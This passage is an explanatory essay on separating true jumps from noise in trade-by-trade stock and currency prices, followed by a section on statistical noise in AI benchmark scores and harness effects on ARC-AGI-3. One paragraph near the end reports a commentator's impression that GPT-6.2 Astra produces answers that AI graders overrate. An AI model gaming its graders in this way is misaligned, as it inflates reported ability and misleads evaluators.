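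Pre-averaging almost removes outliers by the same mechanism. Each price has a weight of $1/K$ in a window, so a bad price with an error of $S$ moves a pre-averaged return by only $S/200$. A real jump of size $S$ changes every later price, so it moves the return by up to $S/2$, when it falls in the middle of the window. Over all the windows that contain it, the jump adds $S^2$ to RV*, while the outlier adds about $0.0003S^2$. In ordinary RV, the outlier would add $2S^2$.

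The errors cancel only if they vary around zero. If every price in a window is too high by the same amount, the average is too high as well. Rounding can cause a similar problem. If the underlying price stays close to $50.00 and every trade takes place at exactly that price, averaging two hundred trades can't recover movements of less than a cent. Aït-Sahalia and colleagues therefore allow rounding error only in combination with other noise.

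### Removing large jumps from BV*

A real jump still raises BV*, as it raises BV in coarse data, because the example has only 200 separate windows in the day. *Is the diurnal pattern sufficient to explain intraday variation in volatility?* (2026) describes the upward bias as pronounced. This bias makes the estimated jump share too low.

Christensen and colleagues therefore remove the largest jumps before they compute BV*. They set a threshold of

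$$\tau = \frac{3.09}{N^{0.2}}\sqrt{\psi_K\theta\sigma^2+\frac{\omega^2}{\theta}}$$

where 3.09 is the value that a standard normal variable stays below 99.9% of the time. They fill in $\sigma^2$ with BV* and $\omega^2$ with the covariance estimate. An ordinary pre-averaged return has a standard deviation equal to the same square root divided by $N^{0.25}$, so with 40,000 trades the threshold is about 5.2 standard deviations. For a share with a volatility of 20% a year, a jump of a little under 0.3% is enough to cross it.

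For each run of overlapping windows whose pre-averaged returns exceed the threshold, Christensen and colleagues go back to the raw trades, delete the single largest trade-to-trade return and rejoin the price series. They repeat this until no pre-averaged return exceeds the threshold. Deleting every return above the threshold would waste data, because one jump inflates a run of overlapping windows.

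The threshold reflects average volatility over the whole day, so a strong burst of volatility can cross it without any jump. Truncation would then make BV* too low and the jump share too high. Truncation is therefore unlikely to explain a very low estimate of the jump share from this method.

### Simulation results

Christensen and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 simulated days for each of several models, with 40,000 trades a day and a noise ratio of 0.5. In one model, a single jump of random size made up 20% of quadratic variation on average. Another model had an outlier instead of the jump.

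They also dropped the assumption that each error is independent of the last. In real markets, buy orders tend to follow buy orders, so a recorded price that is slightly too high is often followed by another. To imitate this, they let each error carry over 77% of the previous one, a figure they took from the sequence of buys and sells in S&P 500 futures on the day of the flash crash. Grouping trades with the same millisecond timestamp would have given only 41%, so the test is fairly harsh.

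The table gives the average estimates as multiples of $IV$.

| Simulated price and noise | Estimate | Target | $\theta=0.1$ | $0.5$ | $1$ | $2$ | $5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One outlier, independent noise | RV* | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| One outlier, independent noise | BV* | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| One jump, independent noise | RV* | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
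| One jump, independent noise | BV* | 1 | 1.02 | 1.04 | 1.05 | 1.08 | 1.11 |
| One jump, independent noise | BV*, truncated | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| One jump, dependent noise | RV* | 1.25 | 1.26 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| One jump, dependent noise | BV*, truncated | 1 | 1.03 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.04 |

The outlier has almost no effect. RV* includes the whole jump, and truncation removes most of the part left in BV*. With $\theta=1$, these averages imply a jump share of 16% without truncation and 19% with it, compared with a true value of 20%. In two further models with randomly varying volatility and no price jumps, the estimates were between 1.00 and 1.01 at every window length when the noise was independent.

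In the simulation, dependent noise causes an error only in the shortest window, of 20 trades, and the problem disappears with windows of 100 trades or more. Errors that persist from trade to trade take longer to cancel, and the covariance formula captures little of their variance. If each error carries over 77% of the last, the formula captures only $(1-0.77)^2$, or about 5%, of the noise variance. *Dependent Microstructure Noise and Integrated Volatility Estimation from High-Frequency Data* (2017) explains that the problem is hard in general because the averages depend on the variance plus the covariances between errors at every distance, and these are much harder to estimate than the variance alone. Hautsch and Podolskij (2013), in *Preaveraging-Based Estimation of Quadratic Variation in the Presence of Noise and Jumps*, extended the theory to dependent noise and proposed a test for it.

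### The cost of a longer window

Even if longer windows deal with every kind of noise, they also blur the price. With $\theta=5$, the window in the simulation covers 1,000 trades, and the estimated jump share falls to about 17% even with truncation. Christensen and colleagues recommend values of $\theta$ between 0.5 and 2. On real prices, unlike in the simulation, very short windows made their volatility estimates too low, which suggests that the simulated noise leaves out some of what happens in a market.

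Long windows can also bring back the false jumps that come from gaps. BV* multiplies returns a full window apart, so if a burst of volatility is shorter than the window, its large returns are multiplied only by ordinary ones. Even a window of moderate length leaves some of this error. For the fifteen-minute burst in the earlier example, the false JV is a little over 1% with 40,000 evenly spaced trades and $\theta=1$, compared with 3.2% for five-minute returns without noise. Pre-averaged trade data therefore have coarser resolution than single trades, and bursts alone could produce a jump share of around 1%.

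Christensen and colleagues measure time in trades instead of minutes. Trading usually speeds up when prices are volatile, so the window covers less clock time during a burst of volatility. If the number of trades per minute rose ninefold when volatility tripled, volatility per trade would stay the same and the false jump would disappear.

Noise also makes the estimates converge more slowly. Without it, the random error in RV and BV shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$, so halving the error takes four times as many observations. The error in RV* and BV* shrinks in proportion to $1/N^{1/4}$, so halving it takes sixteen times as many. *Inference from high-frequency data* notes that no estimator can converge faster when the price is noisy. In an example from *Modeling high-frequency financial data by pure jump processes* (2012), splitting a day's 23,400 prices into separate blocks of 234 leaves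 just 100 observations. Overlapping windows use the data better, but noisy prices still give a less precise estimate than the same number of accurate ones would.

Measuring the uncertainty of a single day's estimate is even harder. A formal test needs an estimate of the variance of $RV^*-BV^*$. Christensen reports that with $\theta=1$ the usual formula gave a negative variance in about a fifth of simulated samples of 23,400 prices, and in 18% of cases for the fund tracking the S&P 500. Averaging over many days avoids this problem, because we can estimate the average's uncertainty from the spread of the daily estimates.

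### Other ways to remove noise

Realized kernels correct RV by adding covariances between nearby returns. In the simplest case, independent noise adds $2N\omega^2$ to RV and about $-N\omega^2$ to the sum of the products of neighbouring returns, so adding twice that sum to RV cancels the noise.

Two-scale estimators use every trade to measure the noise and sparser data to measure the price. For example, one can compute RV from every 200th price and average it over all 200 possible starting points. This average contains only 1/200 of the noise in the full RV. Subtracting 1/200 of the full RV removes that noise, along with 1/200 of $IV$, which is easy to add back. *Ultra High Frequency Volatility Estimation with Dependent Microstructure Noise* (Aït-Sahalia, Mykland and Zhang, 2005) showed that combining two time scales still works when errors depend on one another. The basic two-scale estimator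 converges more slowly than pre-averaging, with an error proportional to $N^{-1/6}$, but a version with many scales matches the $N^{-1/4}$ rate.

Christensen and colleagues regard kernels, subsampling at two or more scales and pre-averaging as equivalent, to a first approximation, for measuring total quadratic variation. However, standard kernel and two-scale estimators do not separate jumps from the rest of the variation. Pre-averaging suits the measurement of jumps because it produces a new series of returns that can be used directly to compute BV.

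Pre-averaging can also help find when a jump occurred. In *Jumps in Equilibrium Prices and Market Microstructure Noise*, Lee and Mykland average prices in separate blocks and take the difference between each block and the next. They divide each difference by its standard deviation, which depends on both volatility and noise, and test whether the largest result is too large to be due to chance. The threshold has to be high because the largest of many differences will be fairly big even without a jump. With 200 blocks and a 1% significance level, it is about 4.2 standard deviations. The test can detect smaller jumps when there is less noise or more frequent trading.

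Lee and Mykland firmly rejected a model without jumps for trades in IBM shares during August 2007. But their theory assumes constant volatility, and a burst of volatility could produce the same rejection. If volatility triples for a few blocks, a difference only has to be 1.4 times its usual size during the burst to exceed the test's threshold. In their simulations, the test also worked with randomly varying volatility, but the IBM result is stronger evidence against a continuous price with steady volatility than against a continuous price with violent bursts of volatility.

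## How much jump variation remains in trade-by-trade prices?

Christensen and colleagues applied pre-averaging to the trades of the 30 companies in the Dow Jones index, two funds that track the S&P 500 and Nasdaq 100 share indexes, and the dollar's exchange rates with the euro, yen and Swiss franc. The data covered 1,170 trading days from January 2007 to March 2011, including the financial crisis and the flash crash, and contained well over four billion observations after cleaning. Across all 35 assets, jumps made up just over 1% of price variation.

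| Average estimated JV | 15-minute prices | Five-minute prices | Every trade, with pre-averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 Dow Jones stocks | 11.9% | 7.3% | 1.3% |
| Three currency pairs | 9.2% | 8.3% | 0.4% |
| Two index funds | 8.5% | 3.9% | −1.3% |

The same order held for each of the 35 assets separately, with the highest estimate from 15-minute prices and the lowest from trades.

Total volatility hardly changed. For the average stock, it was 31.6% a year using every trade and 31.7% using five-minute prices. The continuous part, as measured by BV, rose from 30.6% with five-minute prices to 31.4% with every trade. (These gaps look smaller than those in the table because JV is calculated from squared volatilities.) Most of the movement attributed to jumps in the five-minute data therefore counted as continuous in the trade data.

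The estimated jump share can be negative even though the true share cannot. On a day without jumps, RV* and BV* estimate the same quantity, each with its own random error, so BV* is larger about half the time. Christensen and colleagues attribute the small negative figures to this kind of error. Averaging over 1,170 days should remove most of it, however, so the method may also have a slight bias. A bias of one percentage point would make little difference to the comparison with 7.3%, but the true figure for stocks could then be 0.3% or 2.3%.

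### Earlier estimates

Christensen and colleagues also listed about thirty earlier papers, whose estimates of the jump share range from 3.1% to 96%. Much of this range comes from how the models treated volatility. Until the late 1980s, economists typically assumed that volatility was constant, so only jumps could account for unusually large returns. Press (1967) attributed 20% of the variation in monthly share prices to jumps, and Jorion (1988) attributed 96% of the variation in the dollar's weekly exchange rate with the German mark. Later models let volatility vary, and their estimates for the S&P 500 were typically between 10% and 20%. Papers that compared RV with BV in five-minute data found between 3.1% and 19.1%.

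The choice of period doesn't explain why the estimate from trades is so much lower. On the same days, five-minute prices gave averages of 3.9% to 8.3%, well within the range of the earlier work.

### Checks on the estimate

Pre-averaging requires a choice of window, so Christensen and colleagues repeated their calculations with many different windows. The jump share barely changed once the window constant $\theta$ exceeded 0.5, but shorter windows left too much noise.

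RV and BV measure the total contribution of jumps but don't locate them. To find individual jumps, Christensen and colleagues used a test by Lee and Mykland that compares each return with recent volatility. They ran it on both five-minute returns and pre-averaged trades.

They also compared each five-minute jump with the "maxgap", the largest gap between consecutive trades in the same five minutes. A step counted as an upward gap only if all of the roughly five prices before it were lower than all of the roughly five after it, which excluded bounces between the buying and selling prices.

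| Average per asset | Jumps found, five-minute prices | Average size | Implied JV | Jumps found, pre-averaged trades | Average size | Implied JV | Average maxgap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks | 178 | 1.11% | 8.0% | 78 | 0.34% | 0.8% | 0.08% |
| Currency pairs | 315 | 0.32% | 9.2% | 63 | 0.14% | 0.6% | 0.03% |
| Index funds | 79 | 0.70% | 3.1% | 82 | 0.26% | 0.7% | 0.04% |

With pre-averaged trades, the test detected less than half as many jumps in stocks and a fifth as many in currencies. It detected about as many as before in the index funds, but the jumps were much smaller. The implied jump shares are close to those from RV and BV at both frequencies, so the fall doesn't depend on one estimator.

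The maxgap is the most persuasive of these checks because it doesn't average over long windows, which could blur real jumps. Across all the jumps, each extra 1% in the size of the five-minute jump went with an increase of less than 0.1% in the largest gap. However, the maxgap measures only the largest single step. If a price rose by 1% over twenty trades in a tenth of a second, the largest step might be 0.05%, and the check would class the move as continuous.

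### A replication with fewer trades

In a University of Vienna master's thesis, *Estimating Jump Variation under Noise with High-Frequency Data*, Thea (2017) repeated the main calculation for nearly the same companies, using Nasdaq order-book data from June 2007 to March 2015. The average jump variation for stocks was 10.8% with 15-minute prices and 7.8% with five-minute prices, close to the original results. When every trade was used, it was 3.0%, more than twice the original figure.

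Thea attributes the difference mainly to stricter cleaning, which left an average of about 21,000 trades a day instead of 36,000. The jump share averaged only 0.2% for stocks with more than 30,000 trades a day but exceeded 5% for all four stocks with fewer than 10,000. In the original data, the seven stocks with more than 50,000 trades a day also average 0.2%.

The averaging window is longer for stocks that trade less often. With $\theta=1$ and evenly paced trading, it lasts $390/\sqrt N$ minutes in a 390-minute trading day. That is about a minute and a half for Apple, Thea's most traded stock, and five minutes for Travelers, the least traded. The trade data for Travelers therefore have no finer resolution than the five-minute prices they were meant to improve on. Travelers had a jump share of 7.4%.

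But longer windows can account for only part of the gap between the two studies. Thea's window was about 30% longer at the average number of trades, and the bias from volatility bursts grows roughly in proportion to the window's length. Even if the original 1.3% were all bias, it would rise only to about 1.7%. Some of the remaining difference is probably noise. When Thea doubled the window to $\theta=2$, the estimate fell to 2%, a much bigger drop than the blurring of real jumps causes in simulations. Cleaning the data can also create jumps. Christensen and colleagues found that a standard filter deleted most trades during a volatile episode because the trade reports lagged behind the quotes, which left a large false jump in the price series.

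Some of Thea's individual figures also look wrong. For example, Exxon Mobil's volatility is 46% a year in the trade data, twice the figure from five-minute prices. The thesis therefore supports the claim that the jump share falls sharply in finer data more strongly than it supports the estimate that 3% remains.

Both index funds again had negative estimates, averaging −0.9%, and Apple's was −3.8%. Thea suggests that the threshold for removing jumps may be unsuitable for heavily traded assets, but that doesn't explain the negative values. Removing too many returns would lower BV* and raise the jump share, while removing too few would still leave BV* no larger than RV* on average. A small bias is more plausible because the funds' estimates were negative in both samples, although the samples share almost four years of data.

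### False alarms and stale prices

Running the same test thousands of times can also produce false jumps. A test with a 1% error rate will flag about ten of every thousand days that had no jump, and these false alarms can outnumber real jumps if real jumps are rare. In *Jumps in high-frequency data*, Bajgrowicz, Scaillet and Treccani (2015) devised a threshold that eliminates these false alarms in large samples. They concluded that up to 90% of the jumps first detected in Dow Jones stocks between 2006 and 2008 were spurious. The remaining jumps did not cluster in time, and none affected all the stocks at once.

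Stale prices also inflate the apparent jump share. When nobody trades at a new price, the recorded price stays the same, and the resulting zero returns make jumps seem to account for more of the variation. Kolokolov and Renò (2024), in *Jumps or staleness?*, re-estimated jumps with methods that allow for this and found that they were much less frequent, and contributed much less to price variation, than earlier papers had reported.

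These results and the trade-by-trade estimates make it fairly safe to say that coarse data overstate jumps during regular trading hours. For large US companies, the remaining jump share is probably between zero and 3%. A more precise estimate is hard to make because the likely biases are about as large as that share.

### News and after-hours trading

In the earlier study, Christensen and colleagues used share prices only from 9:30 to 16:00 New York time, but more than 95% of US companies announce their earnings outside those hours. The later study of earnings announcements covers much of what the first left out, because it uses nearly eight billion trades from 2008 to 2020, including trades made after the close.

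In trade-by-trade prices, jumps accounted for none of the variation on most days without an announcement, but typically for more than half on days with one. In five-minute prices, the typical jump share was about 10% on both kinds of day. The conventional five-minute test found jumps in 14% of the extended sessions without announcements and 40% of those with them. The noise-resistant test found them in 4% and 91%, respectively.

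Reactions in the shares of related companies are further evidence that these jumps are real. When Intel announced its earnings, the noise-resistant test found a jump in the shares of its rival AMD 44% of the time, compared with an average of about 4% for all the stocks on days when none of the companies announced. There is no reason to expect more noise in AMD's share price on Intel's announcement days.

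A few announcements a year can make a large difference to how much of a share's price variation comes from jumps. Suppose a share has 248 ordinary trading days a year, each with one unit of variation and no jumps, and four announcement days, each with ten units, half of them from jumps. Jumps then account for 20 of the year's 288 units, or about 7%. This invented example shows why an estimate of 1% for regular hours can't be applied to all the movement in a share price.

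Bajgrowicz and colleagues matched the jumps they detected with economic news, company announcements and news-agency stories. They found that the vast majority of news caused no jump, although it could cause a burst of volatility. *Jumps Versus Bursts*, which separates jumps from bursts while allowing for noise and stale prices, also found that news was more closely related to bursts than to jumps. These findings are compatible with the earnings study because earnings announcements are a small and unusually important part of the news.

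### How fast must a move be?

The remaining disagreement is partly about what should count as a jump. Even the best price records have limited resolution. In the 2014 study, Christensen and colleagues combined trades with the same millisecond timestamp, so any movement within a millisecond became a single step. Pre-averaging is much coarser and can't separate an instantaneous jump from a move that takes a few dozen trades.

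Some of the jumps after earnings announcements probably took several seconds. Christensen and colleagues measured how quickly prices adjusted by simulating a trader who bought or sold at the available buying and selling prices, depending on whether earnings had beaten analysts' forecasts. The trader made an average of 0.72% per announcement. A five-second delay reduced this to 0.41%, and longer delays left no statistically significant profit. Between 2008 and 2015, however, the trader still made 0.80% after a ten-second delay, so prices were still adjusting at that point. Even so, the noise-resistant test found a jump after 87% of announcements in those years. The maxgap check could class some of these moves as continuous if they consisted of many small steps.

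Drift bursts raise the same problem over longer periods. In *The drift burst hypothesis*, Christensen and colleagues attribute many of the vanished jumps to short trends instead of bursts of volatility, though under either explanation they were not real jumps. They describe some of these moves as "gradual jumps", in which the price moves quickly but continuously to a new level. Most of the drift bursts they found in futures prices moved the price by 0.25% to 2%, and a few moved it by 3% to 8%. Their model also allows a move that begins abruptly and then slows, as prices sometimes do after scheduled news.

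Johnson, Medeiros and Paye (2021), in *Jumps in Stock Prices*, defend a looser definition of a jump. Using hourly values of the Dow Jones averages from 1933 to 2019, they attributed about 30% of variation to jumps before a break in the 1960s, and 14% after it. They accept that hourly prices can't separate a true jump from a brief burst of volatility, but argue that many investors experience the two in much the same way. Their figures measure what they call "jump-like" returns, so the figures don't contradict the 1% from trade data.

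Johnson and colleagues found that the jump-like part of past variation helped forecast stock returns, but found little evidence that the rest did. Over five years, forecasts based on the jump-like part explained 10 to 15 percentage points more of the variation in returns than a forecast based on the historical average. This is a good reason to keep using hourly measures for some purposes, but hourly data can't show whether the predictive power comes from true jumps or from bursts.

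## How noisy is an AI benchmark score?

Economists can estimate the noise in a share price from the price record, because it contains thousands of trades a day. But a published AI score is usually a single number, often with no error bar. On a 30-question mathematics test, two equally able models can easily score ten percentage points apart.

### Sources of error

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger, imaginary pool. A model's true skill is the score it would get on the whole pool, and a different draw might give it a higher or lower score. Language models also usually pick each word partly at random, so a model may get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Models tend to get questions that share a text or topic right or wrong together, so a hundred such questions provide less information than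 a hundred unrelated ones.

Other errors come from how people run the test. Human and automatic graders both make mistakes. The wording of the prompt and the software around the model affect how much of its ability shows. A model may also have seen the questions and answers during training.

| Source of error | Do repeated runs reduce it? | Do more questions reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of questions | No | Yes |
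| Randomness in the model's answers | Yes | Yes |
| Related questions that fail together | No | Only if they come from new texts or topics |
| Grading mistakes | Only if they are random | Only if they are random |
| Prompt and test setup | No | No |
| Leaked questions | No | Only if the new ones are unpublished |

### The standard error of a score

The standard error is the typical size of the error due to chance. If a model answers $n$ unrelated questions, each either right or wrong, and gets a share $p$ of them right, then

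$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For the difference between two models tested independently, the squared errors add up, so the standard error is $\sqrt{SE_A^2+SE_B^2}$. By convention, a difference is statistically significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. At 50% correct, the formula gives these values in percentage points:

| Questions | Standard error of one score | Standard error of a difference | Smallest significant difference |
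|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.1 | 12.9 | 25.3 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 7.1 | 13.9 |
| 500 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 6.2 |
| 5,000 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

Many tests of advanced ability are near the top of this table. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) lists several, including 15 problems from the mathematics contest AIME, 75 machine-learning competitions in MLE-bench and 500 programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Hard questions are expensive to write and check. For example, a set of 510 annotated contracts cost an estimated $2 million.

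A large enough gain can rule out chance even on a fairly small test. FrontierMath has about 300 problems, so its rise from 2% to 25% has a standard error of about 2.6 points. The 23-point rise is nearly nine times that.

The formula is unreliable on small tests because it relies on the central limit theorem, which describes averages of many observations. Bowyer and colleagues simulated 80,000 test results for models with known accuracy. With 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. If a model gets every question wrong, or every question right, the formula gives a standard error of zero. Bowyer and colleagues recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which for a score of 0 out of 30 extends up to about 11%. A later model that gets three of the same 30 questions right may therefore be no better. This also matters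 for emergent abilities, which by definition start near zero.

### More runs or more questions?

Suppose the model has a probability $x_i$ of answering question $i$ correctly. Miller splits the variance of the score into a part due to the choice of questions and a part due to randomness in the answers. If the model answers each question $K$ times, then

$$SE^2 = \frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(x)+\frac{\mathrm{E}[x(1-x)]}{K}\right)$$

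Repeated runs shrink only the second term. In Miller's example, the probabilities $x_i$ are spread evenly between zero and one, so the first term is 1/12 and the second is $1/(6K)$. On a 30-question test, the standard error is 9.1 points with one run and 6.5 with four, and no number of runs can bring it below 5.3. Asking 120 different questions once each requires the same number of answers as the four runs but gives a standard error of 4.6.

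Measurements on real models show the same limit. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) compared small reasoning models over repeated runs with different random seeds, the numbers that determine a model's random choices. A 1.5-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek averaged 28.7% on the 2024 AIME problems, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. For 30 questions at that score, the total standard error of a single run is about 8.3 points. Randomness in the answers accounts for only about a third of the variance. The rest comes from the choice of questions, which would leave a standard error of about 6.7 points after any number of runs.

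The same comparison included six versions of this model that other groups had trained further, with average scores from 24.4% to 34.7%. All six averages are within seven points of the original model's, and two single runs of the original typically differ by about that much. A group that ran each model once could easily have reported a gain or loss that came entirely from the seed. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for comparing scores, also notes that two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

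Turning off the randomness doesn't solve the problem. At a "temperature" of zero, a model always gives its most likely answer, so repeated runs agree. But in Miller's example of a true-or-false test, a question the model would get right 60% of the time now always counts as right, and one it would get right 40% of the time always counts as wrong. The variance due to the choice of questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4, and further runs can't reduce it. A better method for multiple-choice tests is to use the probability the model gives to the correct answer as the score. This isn't possible when the model has to reason at length before it answers.

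Developers can also average a model's scores over neighbouring checkpoints, which are copies saved during training that differ slightly in ability. This is closer to pre-averaging in price data. *Signal and Noise* (2025), which used 30 benchmarks and 375 models, found that averaging over checkpoints consistently reduced noise. Outsiders can't do this for the leading commercial models because the companies don't release the checkpoints.

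Repeated runs can be expensive too. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that a model has to work out without instructions. One run of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at its highest reasoning effort cost $26,098, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a post by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test. Ten runs would cost about $261,000.

### Questions that fail together

The basic formula also assumes that questions are unrelated. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get all its questions wrong. Miller corrects for this by adding a term for pairs of questions from the same group, or cluster:

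$$SE_{\text{clustered}}^2 = SE^2+\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{c}\sum_{i\neq j}(s_{i,c}-\bar s)(s_{j,c}-\bar s)$$

Here $s_{i,c}$ is the score on question $i$ in cluster $c$, and $\bar s$ is the average score. If the model tends to get the questions in a cluster right or wrong together, the products are mostly positive and the error grows.

On DROP, the correction raised the standard error of an Anthropic model's score from 0.44 to 1.34 points. The 9,622 questions therefore gave only about as much precision as a thousand unrelated ones. On MGSM, which has 250 arithmetic problems, each in ten languages, the error nearly doubled. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose by only a tenth, so the size of the correction is hard to guess without the data. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) applies the idea to planning new tests.

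Published error bars often leave out some of this variation. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing (2026), who found that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. The true standard errors would be 1.7 to 2.5 times the reported ones.

### Comparing two models on the same questions

When two models take the same test, some of the error cancels. If the questions happen to be easy, both scores rise and the difference between them changes little. A paired comparison takes this into account by calculating the difference on each question before averaging:

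$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{SE_A^2+SE_B^2-2\rho\,SE_A\,SE_B}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two models' scores across questions.

Suppose model A gets 260 of 500 questions right and model B gets 240. The difference is four percentage points and the unpaired standard error is 3.2, so chance could easily explain it. But suppose the models gave different results on only 60 questions, of which A got 40 right and B got 20. The paired standard error is then 1.5 points, and the same difference is 2.6 standard errors. Calculating the paired error requires both models' results on each question, so someone who has only the two published percentages has to use the larger error.

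Each trade brings a new error to a share price, whereas the scores of different models on a fixed test have part of their error in common. That part cancels when one score is subtracted from another, which makes changes in score more reliable than the scores themselves. However, the cancellation is incomplete if a new model happens to be especially good at the topics on the test.

Detecting a small gain still takes a large test. Miller calculates that a test needs about 969 unrelated questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of three points, even with paired scores correlated at 0.5 and no randomness in the answers. With 198 questions and one random answer to each, the smallest difference a test can detect this reliably is 13.2 points. Using ten answers to each question reduces this to about 7.5 points.

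### How chance produces false jumps

Even with correct standard errors, some equal models will appear to differ if people make enough comparisons. Suppose someone makes 20 independent comparisons between an old model and a new one of equal ability. Each has a 2.5% chance of showing a gain of more than 1.96 standard errors. The chance that at least one does so is

$$1-0.975^{20}\approx 40\%$$

If the reported standard errors are half their true size, the chance rises to about 97%. Bajgrowicz and colleagues dealt with a similar problem in share prices, where thousands of daily tests produced many false jumps.

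The usual remedy is to require a larger gain. With 20 comparisons, a threshold of about three standard errors brings the overall chance of a false gain back to about 2.5%. On a 30-question test at 50% correct, an unpaired gain would then have to exceed 39 points. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compares six models, which form 15 pairs, on 1,497 questions in 14 subjects. It concludes that claims about their ranking need both pairing and a correction for the number of comparisons.

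Chance also inflates record scores. If five equally able models take a test and their errors are independent and normally distributed, the top score is on average 1.16 standard errors too high. For models that get 50% correct, that is 10.6 percentage points on a 30-question test and 2.6 on a 500-question test. If all five answer the same questions, they share part of the error, and only the rest inflates the top score.

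A series of records can therefore rise even when ability doesn't. If five equally capable models are released one after another, the average record starts at the true value and then climbs to 0.56, 0.85, 1.03 and 1.16 standard errors above it. A recorded price that is too high tends to fall back at the next trade, but a lucky score stays in the frontier series until another model beats it. Retesting the record-holder on new questions would remove this bias if the new score always replaced the old one.

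Reporting the best score from several settings can also favor a lucky result, although the effect can be small. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 at six levels of reasoning effort with OpenAI's preferred software. The headline score of 99.9% was the highest of the six, which averaged 98.3%.

### Grading mistakes and leaked questions

Suppose a grader accepts a share $a$ of wrong answers and rejects a share $b$ of right ones. A model whose true accuracy is $p$ can then expect a score of

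$$a+(1-a-b)\,p$$

If a grader rejects 5% of correct answers and accepts 5% of wrong ones, a model with a true accuracy of 90% scores 86%, and every true gain appears a tenth smaller. Changing the grader can also create a false jump. If a new grader accepts 15% of wrong answers instead of 5%, the score of a model with a true accuracy of 50% rises from 50% to 55% even though the model has not improved. Adding questions would not correct this error, and would make the false gain look more certain.

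The error rate can also differ between models. Many tests now use an AI system as the grader, and Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, seems very good at producing answers that AI graders rate highly. This is one commentator's impression, not a measurement. If that impression is right, AI graders overstate the model's ability relative to older models.

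Leaked questions also favour newer models, because a model can learn only from material available before its training ended. Mowshowitz suspects that some leakage contributed to GPT-6.2 Astra's record score on TasteVal, a test of judgment about experiments, where the model scored above the earlier trend. The best protection is to keep the questions secret. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the foundation reports record scores only on puzzle sets that it keeps private.

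A much higher score on public questions than on held-back ones would suggest leakage, but small tests make this hard to establish. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games and 7.8% on the 55 held-back ones. With so few games, the standard error of the difference could be as much as 7.7 points, so the gap of 5.5 points is no evidence of a leak.

### Changes in the test setup

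A change in setup can produce a gain that easily passes a test of statistical significance. In autumn 2026, researchers used GPT-6 Astra to edit 0.016% of the weights, or internal numbers, of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model. Its score on a 500-question mathematics test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%, a gain of about 16 standard errors, which is too large to be luck. But Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) reports that the unedited model scores between 44% and 52% with its long-form "thinking" mode off, its default setting. The 7.9% score came from running it with the mode on, when it repeated itself until it ran out of space on 93% of the problems. The edit mostly stopped this repetition, which the model's makers had already warned about, as the original post acknowledged.

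GPT-6.2 Astra, a leading model, scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness, the software that connects a model to the test, and 70.3% with another, according to Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*. The held-back set has 55 games, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. Scores can be fractional because they depend on how many actions the model needs compared with people, so the formula for right-or-wrong answers gives an upper limit on the sampling error. That limit is about 6.2 points for the lower score. The 29.7-point gap between the harnesses is almost five times as large.

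The two harnesses differ mainly in what information the model keeps between moves. With ARC Prize's standard harness, it keeps only the notes it writes. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, also keeps the model's private reasoning and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described the effect for GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped moves with a summary, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

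The harness also changes how much other settings affect the score. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra's score with the standard harness ranged from 17.5% at low reasoning effort to 62.7% at the maximum. With the adapter, it stayed between 96.7% and 99.9% at every level.

OpenAI argues that tests should use the same settings as its customers. ARC Prize replies that a common interface gives a fairer comparison between companies, and that a truly general AI should be able to solve the games without special support. Both positions are reasonable because the two setups measure different things, and ARC Prize now reports both scores. For measuring change over time, keeping the setup the same matters more than which setup is used. But even the standard harness has changed, because ARC Prize revised its default prompt to explicitly invite models to carry information forward.

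The choice of harness can also reverse a ranking. With the standard harness, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 81.2% to 70.3%. In the main results table on ARC Prize's website, GPT-6.2 Astra leads by 100% to 97.72%. Fable's 10.9-point lead may be luck, since the unpaired standard error of that difference could be as large as eight points.

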